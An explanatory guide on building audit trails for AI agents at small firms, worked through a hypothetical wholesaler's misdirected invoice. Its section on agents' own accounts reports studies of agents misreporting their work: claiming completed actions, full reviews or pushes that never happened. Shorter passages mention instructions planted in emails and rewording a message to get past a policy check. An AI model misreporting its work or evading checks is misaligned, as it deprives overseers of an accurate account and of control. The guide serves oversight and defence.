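# Logging, alerting and audit trails for AI agents in small and mid-sized organisations

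## What an agent audit trail is and what it is for

An agent audit trail is a record of an AI agent's actions that is complete and trustworthy enough for someone else to establish who or what took each action, when and with what permission. Businesses have long kept such records for their staff, for example in payment systems and mail servers. Agents are harder to audit because one agent acts through several systems within seconds, sometimes under an employee's account, and then writes a fluent account of its work that may be wrong. In practice, an organisation of roughly 5 to 250 people needs to know whether the records in the products it pays for would let it work out later what its agent did.

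### The basic terms

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, with little or no human action between steps. A tool call is one request by the agent to another system, such as a database query, an email or a refund. A trigger is a condition that starts the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate uses this term in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A run is everything the agent does in response to one trigger, from the first input to the last action. If a customer's email arrives and the agent reads it, looks up the order and replies, that is one run.

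A run leaves records in at least two places. The agent's platform writes the agent log, which lists the tool calls and sometimes their contents. Each system the agent acted on writes an application log. For example, the mail server has an entry for the message the agent sent, and the customer database may have one for the customer record it opened. The same email can therefore appear twice, once in the agent log as a tool call and once in the mail server's log as a message from an account to an address.

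A firm can keep many logs and still not have an audit trail. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* is a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around an operation, from its start to its result.

An alert notifies a person that a recorded event has met a set condition, such as a refund exceeding a certain amount.

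### One wrong invoice

A hypothetical wholesaler with 30 employees uses an agent that reads a shared mailbox and the customer database, sends replies, issues refunds and starts shipping workflows. All figures in this example are invented. The agent makes 200 runs on a working day, with about eight tool calls in each. That is about 1,600 calls a day, including about 10 refunds. One day, a reply to one customer includes another customer's invoice.

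The recipient complains, and the office manager has to find out what happened. The agent's chat history contains the customer's question, the reply, and a closing summary in which the agent reports sending the requested invoice. Nothing in it looks wrong, but the error could have several causes. The agent may have searched under the wrong customer number, or the database may have returned the wrong file for the right number. Text in an earlier email may have led the model to the wrong invoice. A colleague with access to the shared mailbox may have attached the file by hand. The repair depends on the cause, and so does the number of other customers likely to have received the wrong document.

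| Record | What writes it | What it would normally contain about the invoice | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | The agent's product | The customer's question and the text of the reply | The database query and the account behind it |
| Agent's summary | The language model | A sentence stating that the invoice went out | Which invoice, and from whose record |
| Agent log | The agent's platform | The tool calls in order, with their parameters if the product keeps them | Confirmation that the other systems did what the calls requested |
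| Application log | The mail server or database | The account, the time, the recipient or the record opened | The run to which the action belonged |

The manager needs the last two together because tools carry out many of an agent's actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that those tools may operate outside what the agent system monitors.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

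Instructing the agent to write fuller summaries could help a reader, but the model would still be describing its own work, whereas the software around the model logs each call as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these two kinds of record in a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable log and a final report, the median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session.

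Much of that is brevity, as they acknowledge, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. Reports on short sessions also covered a larger share of the work, so I would not apply the figure to the wholesaler's eight-call runs. I think a second result is more troubling for anyone investigating an incident.

The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, with only six types of action and a handful of claims per report, and the data cannot show why the pattern occurs. Still, the wholesaler's summary fits the pattern, since it describes what the run was meant to do.

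Reports can also be false. In one case that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the report stated that the agent had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command. They did not trust their overall count of false claims, because the language model that did the counting agreed poorly with human coding. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a narrower claim that can be checked against tool calls. They asked twelve models to review folders of files and checked whether at least one line unique to each file had reached the model. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4 per cent ended in a response that claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 5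 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so age does not explain the result, but the rates may differ for shorter jobs such as answering an email.

The closest evidence to the wholesaler's case comes from simulated customer service. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed test conversations in which agents handled requests such as returns and refunds. The final state of a database determined whether the agent had succeeded. Of 4,029 retail conversations, 895 failed, and in 47 per cent of those failures the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action that had not taken place. Such false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all the retail conversations, which is a serious rate for a firm that issues refunds. The models tested predate the current generation, and the rate for newer ones could differ.

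Advani also gave the recorded conversations to five language models and asked them to judge whether the task was complete. On a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, none scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Whether the task was complete could be determined from the database but not reliably from the conversation, which is a good reason to check the application's records as well as the agent's.

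An agent's report may misdescribe what the agent observed or produced even when the task succeeded, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Users also meet this problem outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 679 cases, 10.3 per cent of its total, as agents misrepresenting the actions they had performed. These cases come from complaints, so they cannot establish how often misreporting happens in ordinary use.

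### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an accident much like the wholesaler's. A company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company then has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

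Accountability, auditability and auditing are distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether the system followed the rules and to assign responsibility if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is examining the evidence and reaching a verdict.

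The wholesaler starts auditing when the complaint arrives, but what it can audit depends on the product and settings it chose much earlier. If no system recorded which invoice the agent requested, the office manager cannot add that detail afterwards.

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they break down into five conditions. The claim follows almost directly from their definition of accountability. In the everyday sense, a firm can accept blame without a log, since the owner can apologise to both customers and pay compensation. But without a log, the owner cannot explain the mistake or give the other customers a well-founded assurance that it did not affect them.

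A complete record of an action does not establish that the action was right, or that anyone took responsibility for it. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail from a "decision trail", which would also preserve the evidence available at the time, what a human reviewer saw and who owned the final decision. Suppose the wholesaler required the office manager to approve each refund. An entry with the manager's name and the time would show that the manager approved the refund. But if the manager had relied on the agent's summary of the customer's complaint, and the summary was wrong, an investigator would also need that summary.

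### Three uses that need different records

People keep records of what agents do so that they can fix faults, notice trouble and prove what happened. A single product may be sold for all three purposes, but their requirements conflict.

Fixing a fault requires detailed records. If the agent keeps misreading order numbers, it helps to have the full prompt, the text the database returned, the error messages and the timings. A few examples are usually enough, and they can be deleted once the fault is fixed. Noticing trouble requires much less detail about each run, such as the number of refunds in the past hour or the amount of the largest, but the records must cover every run and promptly reach someone who can act on them.

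To serve as proof, an audit trail must record every consequential action, including who or what took it, when, with what permission and with what outcome. The firm must also be able to show that nobody has altered the entries. The full text of each prompt may matter less. The firm must keep the record long enough to cover the delay before a complaint arrives, which could be months.

A sample of runs that is adequate for one purpose can be inadequate for another. Suppose the wholesaler's agent product keeps full records of a random tenth of its runs, which is ample for debugging. It would keep 20 of the day's 200 runs and, on average, one of the 10 refunds. There would be a 90% chance that it had discarded the run with the wrong invoice.

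Keeping everything in full also causes problems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that long reasoning chains and large amounts of contextual data make agent logs very big, and that much of the content is repetitive or loosely structured, which makes meaningful signals hard to extract. An office manager with 1,600 full tool calls a day to review would have trouble storing them and no practical way to notice anything in them.

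### What is different about a small organisation

AI use rises with firm size but is no longer limited to large firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 37 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees and 32 per cent of those with 100 to 249, in data to 3 May 2026. Among firms with four or fewer employees, it was below 20 per cent. The gap was wider across the OECD countries in 2025, when 52 per cent of enterprises with 250 or more employees used AI, against 20 per cent of all enterprises with at least 10, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), a preprint that draws on Eurostat data, gives 23 per cent for German firms with 10 to 49 employees, the wholesaler's size class.

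These figures count any use of AI, including an employee drafting text with a chatbot. Far fewer businesses use agents. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, only 7 per cent of the businesses that used AI had adopted agentic AI. That is about one in a hundred of all businesses, since 80 per cent neither used AI nor planned to. A Goldman Sachs survey found a higher share, 18 per cent of AI users, but it covered graduates of the bank's own small-business programme, who are not typical. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that, in the same survey, 54 per cent used AI features in software they already had and 12 per cent had custom-built tools.

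A company that builds an agent can decide what it logs, while a company that buys one gets the records the vendor chose to make, on the terms of the plan it pays for. The buyer can influence those records mainly by choosing the product and its settings. Much of the advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* assumes more control than this. The agencies address their recommendations on building in logs mainly to developers and vendors, and they wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The wholesaler's agent arguably exceeds that limit already, because it can access customer data and issue refunds.

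The other difference is staffing. The wholesaler has no security team, so any alert goes to someone with another job to do. An outside company runs its mail and computers, so the people who can retrieve an application log work elsewhere and may charge for their time. The office manager set up the agent, answers complaints about it and can change its settings. When the wrong invoice goes out, the office manager therefore has to investigate their own choices, and may be able to delete the evidence. A large company would make the investigation more independent by dividing those roles among several people. A firm of 30 often cannot, so it has to get some of that independence through its choice of where to keep the records and who else can read them.

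## Listing the agents and finding where their actions leave traces

The wholesaler's office manager knows about the customer service agent because she or he set it up. A salesperson may have connected another agent to a work calendar without telling anyone, and nobody will look for the logs of an agent they have never heard of. An organisation therefore needs to list its agents before deciding anything about logging. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that explaining what agents do requires a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

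### Finding the agents

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that organisations have to search for their agents, because anyone who can send requests to a language model can create one without registering it. Both work for a company that builds controls for agents, and they report no measured results, but the argument also holds for a firm of 30 people. An agent needs access to something before it can do harm, and often someone pays for it, so a search can start with access and payment records.

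The list of connected applications in the firm's email and office suite is a good first place to look. When an employee lets an outside application read a mailbox or calendar, the suite normally uses OAuth, a standard for granting access without handing over a password, and records the consent. An administrator can usually list these consents for the whole firm. PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, an interview with the co-founder of a security company, explains that many agents connect to online business software this way, sometimes with broader permissions than their task needs. People can also create an agent directly inside an application, and the firm's central sign-in system may have no record of it. To find these agents, someone has to check the automation or AI menu of each important application.

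Next, the office manager needs to find out which program holds each API key, a long password that one program uses to send requests to another. The payment service, customer database and shipping system will each typically have a page listing the active keys. The office manager also needs to find out which program uses each account that belongs to no current employee, and which one runs each scheduled workflow.

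Card statements and expense claims show subscriptions that employees bought directly, but not free tools or AI features included in software the firm already pays for.

Asking staff fills some of these gaps, but people do not always answer candidly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use of AI at work and 44 per cent admitted using it in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Those figures cover all AI use, so they may not apply to agents. Still, it would help if the office manager promised that nobody will get into trouble, and asked which tasks now happen by themselves rather than who has an "AI agent".

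Searching the computers is harder. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows and tested it five times on a single workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs. On the same machine, a commercial coding agent left evidence in all six of the layers they examined, including its installation, configuration and history. A home-made agent, written as a short script, left evidence in only two: its connection to the model's provider and the command shell it opened. A list of installed software would include the commercial agent but not the script.

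The detector found each test agent in most runs, but in a separate test only about one scan in three caught an agent that worked intermittently. The tests covered one workstation and few programs, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other firms. The difference between packaged and home-made agents probably holds more widely, because it follows from how Windows registers software. Configuration files can also help, since many list the tools available to an agent even when it is not running.

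An agent that runs on its vendor's servers leaves no such traces on a laptop. If the wholesaler's agent is one of these, scanning every computer in the building would not find it, but checking the consent list would. For a firm that mostly buys online services, I expect an afternoon spent checking the account and key pages to find more agents than a scan of the laptops.

These searches will produce lists that don't match, and Oswal and Cadeddu regard the mismatches as the useful result. If an agent on the wholesaler's list has no working key, the list is probably out of date. If a key is in use but doesn't belong to any listed agent, someone needs to find out why. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend repeating the comparison periodically.

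### What to write down for each agent

A spreadsheet is enough to list the agents at a company with 30 employees. Each row should give the agent's owner, its trigger, the account it uses, the systems it can reach and the most harmful action it could take. For the wholesaler's agent, the owner is the office manager and the trigger is a new email in the shared mailbox. The agent uses the office manager's own login and can reach the mailbox, the customer database, the payment service and the shipping system.

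The most harmful action an agent could take depends on its permissions, which may extend beyond its usual work. This agent normally opens one customer's record at a time, but if its login can export the whole database, the entry should read "sends the full customer list to a stranger", and the firm should make sure a log would record it.

The owner has to be a named person. SC Media's *The hidden identity challenge of agentic AI* argues that this person should remain accountable for what the agent may do, and suggests asking, whenever an employee leaves, whether they created agents that are still running. At the wholesaler, closing a departing office manager's account could stop the customer service agent overnight, while leaving the account open would let the agent keep acting under a former employee's name.

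Each change to a row in the list also needs a date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to log changes to identities and privileges. An investigator needs to know what the agent could do on the day a wrong invoice went out, and an up-to-date list shows only what it can do today.

### Four places where a trace can arise

An agent's action can leave a trace in the agent's platform, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the application that carries out the action, the sign-in service, the device or the network.

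The agent platform's log has the most context. It can link a customer's email to the database query and reply that followed. However, it cannot confirm the effects of the query or reply, and it covers only the steps the vendor chose to record. If a tool calls another service on its own, the log may record only the agent's call to the tool.

A gateway is software that passes an agent's requests on to the tools. It can record requests from several agents in one format, regardless of who made the agents. It can't record requests that take another route, and it may record too little about those it handles. As Oswal and Cadeddu point out, permission to reach the payments system doesn't specify which payments the agent may make, and the recipient and amount are in the body of the request. A gateway log that keeps only addresses would omit both. Many small firms will have no gateway, because the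 products they buy call the tools directly.

The application's own log is the best evidence of the effect of an agent's action, but it usually doesn't record the agent's run or the email that started the run. Some applications log changes but not reads, so an agent could open a hundred customer records without leaving an entry in the log.

The sign-in service, or identity provider, checks credentials and grants access. Its log can show when the agent connected and with what permissions, but little of what the agent did afterwards. Device records can show that a program ran on the device. Network records can show a connection to a model's provider. However, Canale and Soulis note that network records do not identify the program that made the connection, and that they miss laptops used outside the office network and models that run locally.

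Researchers have mostly worked on the first of these places. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies on making, organising and analysing agent logs, and compares how 16 of them make logs. Most of the 16 add code inside the agent's software to report each model call or tool call as it happens. This preserves the context, but it works only where the software exposes that context.

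A smaller group of methods intercepts activity at a boundary, such as a gateway or the operating system. One monitors an agent's traffic and its effects on the computer from outside the application. Recording at the boundary can catch actions that the agent's own software doesn't record, but someone has to work out which agent and task each action belongs to. Only a few approaches combine records from inside and outside the application, and Wang and colleagues cite two. They also found that fewer methods record the permission behind an action than its inputs and results, which is a serious gap for an audit trail.

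The review generally left out industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so it is a better guide to research prototypes than to products on sale. A small firm has an advantage over a researcher starting from nothing, because its mail server and payment service already keep records outside the agent. But it often lacks a way to match those records with the agent log, as the wholesaler's systems show.

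| System | Trace of the agent's action | What the trace lacks | Who can retrieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | The triggering email and the tool calls, with parameters if the product keeps them | Proof of the effect in other systems | Office manager, within the limits of the plan |
| Gateway | None, because the wholesaler has no gateway | Everything | Nobody |
| Mail server | Account, time and recipient | The run, and whether the agent or the office manager sent the message | Outside IT company |
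| Customer database | Changes to records, and possibly reads | The run, and whether the agent or the office manager opened the record | Office manager or the database's vendor |
| Payment service | Amount, time, recipient and account | The email that led to the refund | Office manager |
| Shipping system | The workflow and the order number | The reason for starting it | Office manager or the system's vendor |
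| Sign-in service | The connection and its permissions | What the agent did once connected | Outside IT company |
| Office computers and network | None, because the agent runs on its vendor's servers | Everything | Outside IT company |

### When an agent uses an employee's login

The wholesaler's agent acts through the office manager's login. When the agent sends a reply, the mail server checks the credential and logs the reply under the office manager's account. Oswal and Cadeddu conclude that an agent using a person's credential is indistinguishable from that person in every downstream log.

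Some logs also keep a network address or the name of the connecting program, which might distinguish the vendor's server from an office computer. But the investigator would have to know which address belonged to the vendor, and an agent running on the office manager's own laptop would have the same address as the laptop. The sign-in log may not help either. SC Media's *Your AI agent can't be authenticated by a password reset email* warns that agents using a login designed for people produce sign-in events that look human.

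Comparing times is not much better. Over an eight-hour day, 200 runs is about one every two and a half minutes. If most end with a reply, almost any email the office manager sends by hand will fall within a minute or two of one from the agent.

The practice appears to be common. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 31 per cent of organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43 per cent relied on shared service accounts (accounts for software rather than a person). In the same survey, 68 per cent could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a human's. Aembit, which sells access controls for such software, commissioned the survey, and ITPro gives no breakdown by firm size, so these percentages may not hold for firms like the wholesaler.

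The most direct fix is a separate agent identity, an account or credential that only one agent uses. The mail server's entry then names the agent, and the firm can reduce the agent's permissions or disable its account without locking out the office manager. The extra account may cost another licence fee, but if a second agent shares the account to save that fee, the two agents become hard to tell apart.

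A separate account does not show on whose behalf the agent acted, which matters when several employees give work to the same agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that an organisation needs to know which credential the agent is using, whose authority it is using and for what task. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a form of delegation in which the access token, the digital pass that an application checks, identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. The wholesaler's case is simpler because a customer's email starts each run, rather than an employee's request. The responsible person is whoever granted the agent its permissions, and that person is already listed in the inventory.

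Even if the agent had its own account, its ten refunds in a day would all appear under one name. To connect a refund to the email that prompted it, every record from a run needs to include the same run identifier. The sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has one identifier for the whole workflow, another for the current task and a third for the task that called it. An investigator can use these to trace a refund back to the start of the run, even if one agent handed the work to another.

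A bought application may have no field for such a value. The agent's software could instead put it in a free-text field, such as the reference on a refund. Alternatively, the agent log could record the number that the payment service returns with each refund, so that both records contain it. Either way, ordinary software should copy the value, since a language model might copy it wrongly.

A run identifier also helps when the agent shares a login with people. If all the agent's actions carry an identifier, a log entry without one probably came from a person. That inference fails if the software ever omits the identifier, so a separate account is safer where the product allows it.

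Neither repair shows why the agent acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical attacker who exploits a purchasing agent's access through a compromised tool. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because the actions took place under the agent's identity. At the wholesaler, the mail server could correctly record the agent as the sender of the wrong invoice even if the cause was text that someone had planted in an earlier email. Finding that text would require the agent log.

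### What the developer supplies and what the firm configures

Some of these records exist only if the agent's developer builds them in. The developer must make the software capture inputs, tool calls, parameters and results, attach a run identifier, and give customers a way to inspect what the agent did. The software may also capture intermediate reasoning, such as plans the agent considered and dropped, although this text is the model's own account of it.

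The deploying organisation has to set up logging to suit how it uses the agent. The wholesaler has to switch on the records it needs, create the agent's account, limit its permissions and decide who receives alerts. It also has to turn on the logs of the mail server and database, which the agent's developer does not control. The outside IT company may do the work, but the office manager has to ask for it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want operators to use independent monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs, which is possible only if the firm keeps both. If several agents pass work to one another, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records linked.

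Before buying, the office manager can ask the vendor whether every tool call appears in the log, whether the log keeps the reference numbers that other systems return, and whether the agent can have its own account. If the product connects only through an ordinary user login, the firm may still be able to give the agent a user account that no employee uses.

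## Deciding what each record must contain

A vendor can truthfully promise that the log includes every tool call even if each entry holds only a time and a tool name. At the wholesaler, such a log would show that the agent fetched an invoice and sent an email, but not whose invoice it was. The office manager therefore needs to decide which details each entry should hold, and the simplest way is to start from the questions someone will ask after a mistake.

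### From questions to fields

After the misdirected invoice, the office manager needs to know which email started the run, which customer the agent looked up, which invoice came back, who received it and whether anyone approved the reply. Surapani and colleagues give a more general list for any tool call, including how authority passed from a person to the agent, which system the agent acted on and what limits applied. Their list covers reading data as well as changing it, which matters at the wholesaler because the agent may have gone wrong when it read a customer's record, before it sent anything.

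Each question leads to a field that belongs in the record of every tool call.

| Question | Field | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| When did this happen? | Time, with time zone | 10:14:32, one hour ahead of UTC |
| Which job did it belong to? | Run identifier | One value on all records of the run |
| Which step led to it? | Parent step | The search that produced the invoice |
| Which software acted? | Agent identity and version | The customer service agent and the version of its instructions |
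| For whom did it act? | Person acted for | The office manager, who granted the access |
| Which model chose the step? | Model version | The exact model name that the provider returned |
| What started the run? | Triggering input | The customer's email, or its identifier |
| What allowed the action? | Permission or approval | The access right, and the approver if there was one |
| What did the agent use? | Tool | The function that sends email |
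| What did it request? | Arguments | The recipient, text and attachment |
| What came back? | Result | The mail system's confirmation |
| Did an earlier attempt fail? | Error or retry | The failed attempt and the reason |

The time zone matters because different systems may record times in different zones. If the payment service uses UTC and the mail server uses local summer time, an hour ahead, an office manager who matches entries by time could be looking at the wrong run. The wholesaler's agent makes about 25 runs an hour, so that run could be about 25 places away from the right one.

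The version field should cover the agent's instructions and list of tools as well as the vendor's software. If the office manager rewrites the instructions, the agent may behave differently even though its name hasn't changed. The vendor may also switch to a new model without telling customers, so the model needs a separate field.

The record should identify every email and document that the agent opened during the run, because the triggering input is often only part of what the agent read. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path by which authority reached an agent from the path by which information reached it. An inbox lies on both paths because the agent has permission to read it and strangers can put text in it. If someone planted an instruction in an older email, a record of the triggering email alone would miss it.

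A permission is a standing right, such as access to the payment service, while an approval is a person's decision about one action. An empty approval field could mean that the action needed no approval or that the software failed to record one, so it is better to write "none required" in the first case.

### Extra fields for data, messages and workflows

When an agent reads data, the record should also contain the system, the query, the identifiers of the records returned, and the number of rows and fields. The query and identifiers help locate the cause when the agent retrieves the wrong invoice. If the agent searched for the wrong customer number, the error is in the query. If the number was right, the office manager should check the database or the tool that reads it.

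The log should record how many rows the agent retrieved, to distinguish a lookup of one customer from an export of the whole customer list. It should also record the number of fields, ideally with their names, which can show whether the agent received only a delivery address or bank details too. Copying the data into the log is usually unnecessary, because the office manager can open the original using its identifier. But people edit customer records, so the log should also keep the version or the time of the last change.

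The record of a message must contain every recipient, the final text or its hash, the attachments, the mail system's message identifier and the approver. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text or file. The same content always gives the same hash, and in practice any change gives a different one. The office manager can use a hash to confirm that a saved email is identical to the one the agent sent, but cannot rebuild a lost email from it. A hash is therefore enough only if the full text is kept elsewhere, such as in the sent folder.

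The record should contain the text as sent, since an approver may have edited the agent's draft. A file name is weak evidence of what was attached, because every customer's invoice might be called "invoice.pdf". The invoice number or a hash of the file would identify the attachment. The message identifier links this record to the matching entry in the mail server's log.

A workflow continues after the agent's tool call ends. When the wholesaler's agent starts a shipment, the shipping system might accept the request immediately, then reserve the stock, book a courier and notify the customer. "Success" in the agent log may mean only that the system accepted the request. The record should therefore include the workflow and its version, the trigger, the later steps, the final outcome and how to reverse it.

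Much of the advice on how to reverse a shipment is the same each time, so the firm can keep it in its list of agents. Each record then needs only the details specific to that shipment, such as the courier's booking number and the latest time for cancelling. The same approach works for refunds, where the record needs the amount and the payment service's reference number.

### The five conditions of auditability

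An audit trail can record many fields and still be unusable. Nian and colleagues work backwards from what an auditor should be able to determine: what the action was, in what context it took place, whether it complied with a rule, who or what was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each of these five findings requires one condition to be met.

The first part requires *action recoverability*, which means the record must include the actions that matter in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry that shows the agent queried a database, but includes neither the query nor the data returned, does not meet this condition.

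*Lifecycle coverage* means recording the stages around an action, including failed attempts, approvals and handovers between agents. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and tries again. A person then approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell a routine message from an attempt to get around the check. Lifecycle coverage is hard to measure because a stage missing from the log may never have happened. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each stage explicitly, but they leave the problem unsolved.

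The third condition is *policy checkability*, which means someone can tell from the record whether an action complied with a rule. It applies only to rules a machine could check, such as "refunds above the limit need prior approval". Nian and colleagues exclude rules that depend on interpreting meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer. The wholesaler can sometimes replace such a rule with a checkable one. For example, "never send customer data to the wrong person" could become "the customer on an attached invoice must match the customer linked to the recipient's address". The new rule would need an exception for an accountant who handles several customers' invoices.

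*Responsibility attribution* requires a record of the whole chain from the person who initiated or authorised the action to the tool that carried it out. For one of the wholesaler's refunds, the chain runs from the office manager who gave the agent access, to the agent, to the payment service. The chain is longer if one agent passes the task to another, and many records include only the last link.

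Finally, *evidence integrity* means protecting the record against unnoticed changes, for example with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. The other conditions depend on this one, because a detailed record is poor evidence if the person under investigation could have rewritten it.

These conditions are a useful checklist, but not a tested standard. Nian and colleagues have not measured all five on a single working system, and they argue only informally that five are enough. They also give no guidance on what score is sufficient, so a small firm will have to set its own thresholds. The wholesaler issues only about ten refunds a day, so it could reasonably require that every one appear in the record.

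### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Action recoverability has two measures, both of them fractions:

*action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions*

*record fidelity = the average, over the actions that appear in the record, of (needed fields that are recoverable ÷ fields needed)*

The firm decides which actions are relevant and which fields each one needs. Coverage and fidelity can differ sharply. If the wholesaler kept full records of one refund in ten and none of the others, its coverage of refunds would be 10 per cent and its fidelity 100 per cent. If it logged every refund but recorded only the name of the tool, it would have full coverage and very low fidelity.

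In the misdirected invoice example, suppose that two of the actions, fetching the invoice and sending the reply, each need six fields. With the poor record, the office manager has an agent log with only times and tool names, and a mail server log with the account, time, recipient and message identifier. The sufficient record also has the other fields. Neither record includes the sent folder.

| Field needed | Action | Poor record | Sufficient record |
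|---|---|---|---|
| Time with zone | Both | Present | Present |
| Run identifier | Both | Missing | The same value on both actions |
| Agent identity | Both | Missing, because the agent uses the office manager's login | The agent's own account |
| Customer number searched for | Fetching the invoice | Missing | Present in the arguments |
| Number of the invoice returned | Fetching the invoice | Missing | Present in the result |
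| Emails read beforehand | Fetching the invoice | Missing | The identifier of each email |
| Recipient | Sending the reply | Present in the mail server's log | Present in both logs |
| Invoice attached | Sending the reply | Missing | The invoice number and a hash of the file |
| Mail system's message identifier | Sending the reply | Present in the mail server's log only | Present in both logs |

Both actions appear in the poor record, so its coverage is 100 per cent. It has one of the six fields needed for fetching the invoice and three of the six for sending the reply, which gives an average fidelity of 33 per cent. That figure is too high unless the office manager has already matched the mail server's entry to the right run, because the calculation counts fields from every log together. Without that match, the reply also has only one usable field, and fidelity falls to 17 per cent.

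The poor record lacks the fields that would distinguish the possible causes. In every case, the office manager sees only that the agent fetched something and an email went out. With the sufficient record, if the agent had searched under the wrong number, that number would not match the customer who wrote in. If the search was right but the database returned the wrong file, the invoice number would not match the search. The office manager could also open the earlier emails to look for planted text. If a colleague had sent the reply by hand, it would have come from a different account and would have no run identifier.

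The office manager could tell from the complaint, or from the copy in the sent folder, which invoice went to this customer. But to find out whether other customers had received the wrong document, the manager would have to open the attachments one by one. If every record included the invoice number and the recipient, a simple comparison would find the mismatches.

Recording more fields does not have to slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues built and tested a program that sits between a model and its tools and records each call's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while they put a model's usual response time at 1 to 30 seconds. An independent test would be welcome, but the result suggests that storage and privacy are better reasons than speed for leaving a field out.

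### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

An average can hide the absence of an essential field. Suppose the wholesaler fixes everything in the poor record except the invoice number, which is still missing from both actions. Each action now has five of its six fields, so fidelity rises to 83 per cent. But nobody can use the logs for their intended purpose, which was to check whether an attached invoice belonged to its recipient.

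Nian and colleagues state a general proposition that a rule is undecidable if any field needed to decide it is missing from the records of every step that could supply it, including any approval steps. An auditor then cannot conclude whether the agent complied with the rule or broke it.

Checking whether the rule was followed requires every field on the list. If a field is missing from every record, neither combining the records nor adding more of the same kind can supply it. The wholesaler's agent makes about 400,000 tool calls in a working year of 250 days. If the log has no field for the approver, nobody can tell from those entries whether the office manager approved the larger refunds.

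As Nian and colleagues acknowledge, this is not a deep result, since it follows closely from what they mean by "required" and "decidable". It is also too strict for some rules. If only refunds above a certain amount need approval, a smaller refund complies whether or not the log has an approval field, so the missing field affects only the larger ones. The proposition also concerns the whole surviving record, not only the log. If the firm keeps signed approval forms in a folder, they can supply the missing field, provided someone can match each form to a refund.

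A firm can check its logs before anything goes wrong. The office manager can write down a few rules and, for each one, look for a log that holds every field needed to check it. The rule about invoices needs the recipient and the invoice number. The rule about refunds needs the amount, the approver, and the times of the approval and the refund. A rule that the agent may open only one customer's record per run needs the run identifier and the record identifiers.

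Some rules may not need the agent log. If the wholesaler has a rule to ship goods only after payment, the payment and shipping logs could show whether it followed the rule, as long as both contain the order number. Nian and colleagues call the share of rules that can be checked from a record the *structural policy decidability rate*. For a small firm, that share may be a more useful target than average fidelity, because each rule that cannot be checked shows which field is missing.

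### Two published formats

Most small firms will not design their own log format, but they may buy products that follow a published one. Two published formats are worth comparing because they have different purposes and both are unfinished.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for producing and sending logs and traces. A trace records one job as a set of spans. Each span covers one timed operation and can refer to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines common names for operations such as invoking an agent, retrieving data and executing a tool. It also names fields for the agent's identity and version, the conversation, errors and the amount of text processed. Separate fields record the model the software requested and the model that responded, which would reveal a substitution.

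Following these conventions does not guarantee a detailed record. In April 2026, the conventions required only the operation and the model's provider for every agent call. Other fields, such as the agent's name and version, were required only when available. The chat history and the agent's instructions were optional, and someone had to choose to record them. None of the required or recommended fields for an agent call covered an approval or the person for whom the agent acted. A developer can add such fields, but a buyer should not assume that a product has them.

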